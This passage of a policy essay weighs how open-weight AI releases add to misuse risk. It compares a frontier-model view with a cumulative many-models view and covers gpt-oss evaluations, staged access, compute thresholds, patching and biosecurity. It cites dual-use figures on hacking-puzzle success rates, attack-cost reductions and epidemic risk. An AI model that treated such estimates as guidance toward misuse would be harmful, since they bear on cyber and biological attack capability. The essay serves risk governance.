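Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers had not given the rival models the same extra training, so those models' true abilities were probably higher than their scores, and gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller. But a determined attacker might find better ways to train gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

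The study also estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles if given about 367 attempts at each. Wallace and colleagues thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

These results are reassuring under the maximum rule, because a model below the best available adds nothing. Under the sum rule, such a model could still add users, attempts or skills, and a comparison of test scores would miss this. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar scores might differ in ease of use. They focused on the larger of the two gpt-oss models because it was more capable. The smaller one can run on a good laptop, so on the many-models view it might deserve at least as much attention.

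### When another model adds something

An attacker who already has a free model gains nothing from another that is equally good. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for the most intensive tests when an open-weight release would surpass the best closed models, and only light measures when it would be well below them.

I think this is right for near-copies, but few new models are copies in every respect. A model with the same test scores might cost a tenth as much to run, work on ordinary computers or refuse fewer harmful requests. It might also find flaws the older model misses, although in AISLE's test a mixture of cheap models found only slightly more than the best single one. One more model probably adds little if it resembles those already available, and more if it reaches people who could not use the others.

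Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises total risk by no more than 5% above its level at the time. After 15 releases at the limit, the risk has doubled, and after 48 it is more than ten times as high, although no developer has broken the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same problem with open-weight models.

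Risk can build up over a series of releases whether it depends on the best model or on many weaker ones. If it depends on the best model, each release has to be slightly better than the best so far to add risk, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach dangerous levels without any obvious jump. If it depends on many models, risk can grow even when no release is better than the last, because each may bring in more attackers.

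If every release were compared with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first release, the fifteenth would show an increase of 108% instead of 5%. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Using a fixed baseline could also lead to a harmless model being blocked because of risks that others had already created. A developer that reported both figures would show how much risk its own release adds and how far the total has risen.

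Comparisons with competitors can also weaken safety standards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how this could happen gradually, through increases in risk too small to notice, or suddenly, if one company lowers its standards and many others follow. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a company that drops a safeguard adds to the harm even if a rival dropped it first. The LessWrong essay *Marginal risk is BS* objects on moral grounds that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse for endangering everyone. It argues that developers should instead agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

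### What each view recommends

| Policy | If the best system matters most | If many models add up |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Restrict the strongest models while defenders prepare | Restrict cheaper models too, if they would bring in many new attackers |
| Open-weight release | Allow it if attackers already have an equal model | Also consider price, ease of use and the effect of earlier releases |
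| Compute thresholds | Useful, because the largest training runs usually reach new abilities first | Too narrow, because they miss small, specialised and later models |
| Patching and biological defence | Protect vital systems before dangerous abilities spread | Protect everyone, including small organisations, for as long as attacks continue |

If risk depends mainly on the best model, staged access, as in Project Glasswing, seems a suitable response, but it may work better against weak attackers than strong ones. Anterola and colleagues guess that limiting a model to approved customers would cut the least skilled attackers' use of it to 0.1% of what it would be with public access, but the most skilled attackers' use only to 9%, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. By their estimate, restrictions would have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm to bring it below $1 billion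 a year. They stress that nobody has shown that any existing access programme does this.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers of open-weight models start with a closed release and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has appeared after enough time. This is a good way to discover common kinds of misuse, but a few months without substantial harm provide little evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for selective openness, in which developers share capable models under suitable conditions and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse.

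The many-models view does not always favour tighter control of releases. If attackers already have dozens of adequate models that nobody can withdraw, blocking one more achieves little, and the money may do more good elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a related case for controls on later steps towards harm, such as those that security companies and sellers of dangerous materials can apply. It objects to proposals in the US Congress that would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models. The case against blocking a release is weakest when the new model can do something dangerous that no available model can, because the release could not be undone.

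Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law covers models above 10²⁶. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds each year would keep such a model covered, but would also cover more and more small developers with harmless products. A compute threshold would probably also have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 much alike because they share a base model, even though their cyber abilities differ greatly.

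Other thresholds depend on what a model can do or how much money or work it saves an attacker. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones within a fixed budget. Kimi K3, an open-weight model behind the frontier, has done so in one of ten runs, so the rule would already apply to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that Magic, an AI coding company, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. An early draft of OpenAI's framework used a doubling of productivity on important cyber tasks. A model can cross either of the last two thresholds without doing anything new, so they fit the many-models view better than most company policies do.

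Patching makes sense on both views because it lowers an attacker's chance of success whichever model they use. The views differ more on what to patch first. If the best model matters most, the urgent task is to find and repair the flaws in vital systems that only such a model could exploit. If the combined risk from many weaker models matters more, it may be more urgent to help small hospitals and water companies install fixes that already exist. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that faster discovery could create a systemic risk if repairs can't keep pace, so money for finding flaws should come with money for fixing them.

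Disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment reduce the harm from any outbreak, including a natural one, so they are useful whether the risk depends on the best model or on many weaker ones. Screening DNA orders is also useful in both cases, though it should stop more novices than experts.

Both views also support protecting the weights of unreleased models, testing open-weight models before their release, and telling defenders early about new abilities, so a government can take these steps before the dispute is settled. Decisions about models somewhat behind the frontier are harder because restricting them burdens researchers and small companies, and the two views imply different estimates of how much danger the restrictions would prevent.

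Safeguards on models and physical barriers may work best together. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if the most capable models had closed weights and strong protection against misuse, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. By their estimate, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.
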